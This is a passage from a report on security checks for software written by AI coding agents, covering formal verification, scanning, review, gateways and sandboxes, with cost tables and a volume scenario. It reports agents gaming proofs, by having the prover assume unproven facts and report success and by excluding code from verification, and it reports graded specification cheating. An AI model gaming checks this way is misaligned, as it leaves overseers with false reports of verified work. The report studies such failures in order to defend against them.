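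### What a proof leaves out

A proof only checks code against its specification. In Philipp's project, an agent writing software for secure remote login put two values in the wrong order when it calculated an encryption key. The code passed every proof because no specification covered the order. The mistake was discovered only when the program couldn't communicate with OpenSSH, which had been written independently.

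Specifications also tend to leave out speed. *AxDafny* verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems, but when run, 44 of the 52 were too slow and two used too much memory. On a public server, a slow enough program is a security flaw because a stranger can overload it with a few requests.

Some "verified" programs have almost no specification. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another team's system with Claude Opus 4.7, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on a set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal statement of what their results should be, because the system's instructions didn't require one. Vempaty's own system does require one, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

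Agents also cheat on proofs. One of Philipp's agents told the prover to assume the facts it couldn't prove, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification instead. Philipp couldn't ban that completely because it is sometimes necessary. In Vero, the grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unfinished specifications as cheating. A team that relies on proofs therefore has to keep agents from changing the specification or the verifier's settings without review.

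### The checks side by side

Human reviewers catch about half of the flaws when they look for security problems, but the hours they need grow with the amount of code. AI review costs cents per change, though someone has to deal with its reports. AI audits find flaws that earlier checks missed, but an expert still has to confirm them. Containment limits the damage from undetected flaws but doesn't detect any.

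| Check | What drives the cost | Share of flaws caught | False alarms | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Almost nothing | Unmeasured | Apps that break until someone grants access | Access that someone grants by mistake |
| Static scanning | Alerts to read | 34% to 54% in one study of AI-written code | A third to a half of alerts in that study | Most missing permission checks |
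| Exploit tests and fuzzing | Features and components to test | Unmeasured | Few | Failures that no test recognizes |
| Memory-safe language | Moving old code | Nearly all memory flaws | Few | Everything else |
| Formal verification | Specifications to write and review | All violations of the specification | Correct code that the verifier can't prove | Whatever the specification omits |
| Human review | Changes to read | About half, when looking for security flaws | Poorly measured | Problems outside the change |
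| AI review | Reports to read | About half of logic errors | Probably many | Flaws that span several files |
| AI audits | Expert time per audit | Unknown | Many before experts check | Settings outside the code |
| Containment | Boundaries to maintain | None | Legitimate actions that it blocks | Misuse of permitted access |

### When the volume triples

Suppose the invented platform's 1,000 monthly changes contain 50 flaws: 10 tables left open to strangers, 16 flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as SQL injection, and 24 permission errors. The database host closes new tables by default. A scanner catches half of the pattern flaws but none of the permission errors. It also raises 100 false alarms, which take staff 10 hours to sort through. That leaves them 150 hours for review, or nine minutes per change, and they catch half of the remaining flaws.

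Coding agents then triple the number of changes to 3,000, but the staff stays the same. The scanner's false alarms now take 30 hours, which leaves 130 hours for review. At nine minutes per change, the staff can read only 867 of the 3,000.

| Check | Flaws caught in 1,000 changes | Flaws caught in 3,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tables closed by default | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 |
| Static scanner | 8 of 16 pattern flaws | 24 of 48 pattern flaws |
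| Human review | 16 of the remaining 32 | 14 of the remaining 96 |
| **Flaws that reach users** | **16** | **82** |

The default and the scanner still stop the same share of flaws, but human review now catches only about 15% of the remaining flaws, down from half. The volume of code has tripled, and five times as many flaws reach users.

The staff could catch more permission errors by choosing which changes to review. If all 72 errors were in the 867 changes they reviewed, they would catch 36 instead of 14, and 60 flaws would reach users. Real permission errors are more spread out, but changes to the code that handles credentials, access rules and incoming messages are a sensible place to start.

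An AI reviewer could read all 3,000 changes and might find 37 of the 72 permission errors. But at the rate Claude Opus 5.5 reported problems in the test of AI reviewers, it would also produce about 6,600 reports. Even at one minute each, checking them would take 110 of the staff's 130 hours. AI review can therefore keep covering every change only if other software first discards most of the weak reports, for example by trying to reproduce each problem.

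If a gateway denied tool calls by default, some permission errors would do no harm, however much code the agents wrote. For example, if half of the 72 permission errors were missing checks on actions that the gateway refuses anyway, those 36 would be harmless, though nobody has measured the real share. Proofs about the gateway would remain valid as long as agents added features around it without changing it. Sandboxes would keep working if every new tool ran inside one. Each part of the code would get less fuzzing as the code grew, unless the team bought more machine time.

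### Choosing checks for small and large platforms

A small agent platform with no security staff should favor protections that work even if nobody reads a report, such as a database that denies access to new tables by default, a memory-safe language and a sandbox for tools. Every tool call should pass through one gateway that denies by default. The gateway should preferably use an existing engine such as Cedar, since writing a new one and proving it correct takes specialists. A scanner is worth adding if the team limits it to a few rules and is willing to let violations block a merge.

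Owners' limited time is best spent checking the access rules, sandbox settings and credentials. Before launch, someone else, or at least a separate AI, should also examine the site as a stranger would. Wiz found Moltbook's open database this way within minutes. The evidence for combining these checks comes mostly from past failures, and nobody has tested the full combination on a live platform.

A large platform should do all of this and can add checks that need specialists. Fuzzing suits the parts that read messages and files from strangers. Formal verification suits the permission engine and the code that handles credentials, which also change less often than the features around them. Verifying the whole platform isn't realistic yet, given how small the verified programs in Vero are. A large platform can also run AI review on every change if it pays for triage, and repeat AI audits as models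 improve.

Permission errors matter most on platforms that host agents, but they are also where the data are most limited. A large platform could collect better data with little effort by adding known permission errors to a private copy of its code each month and counting how many each check finds.
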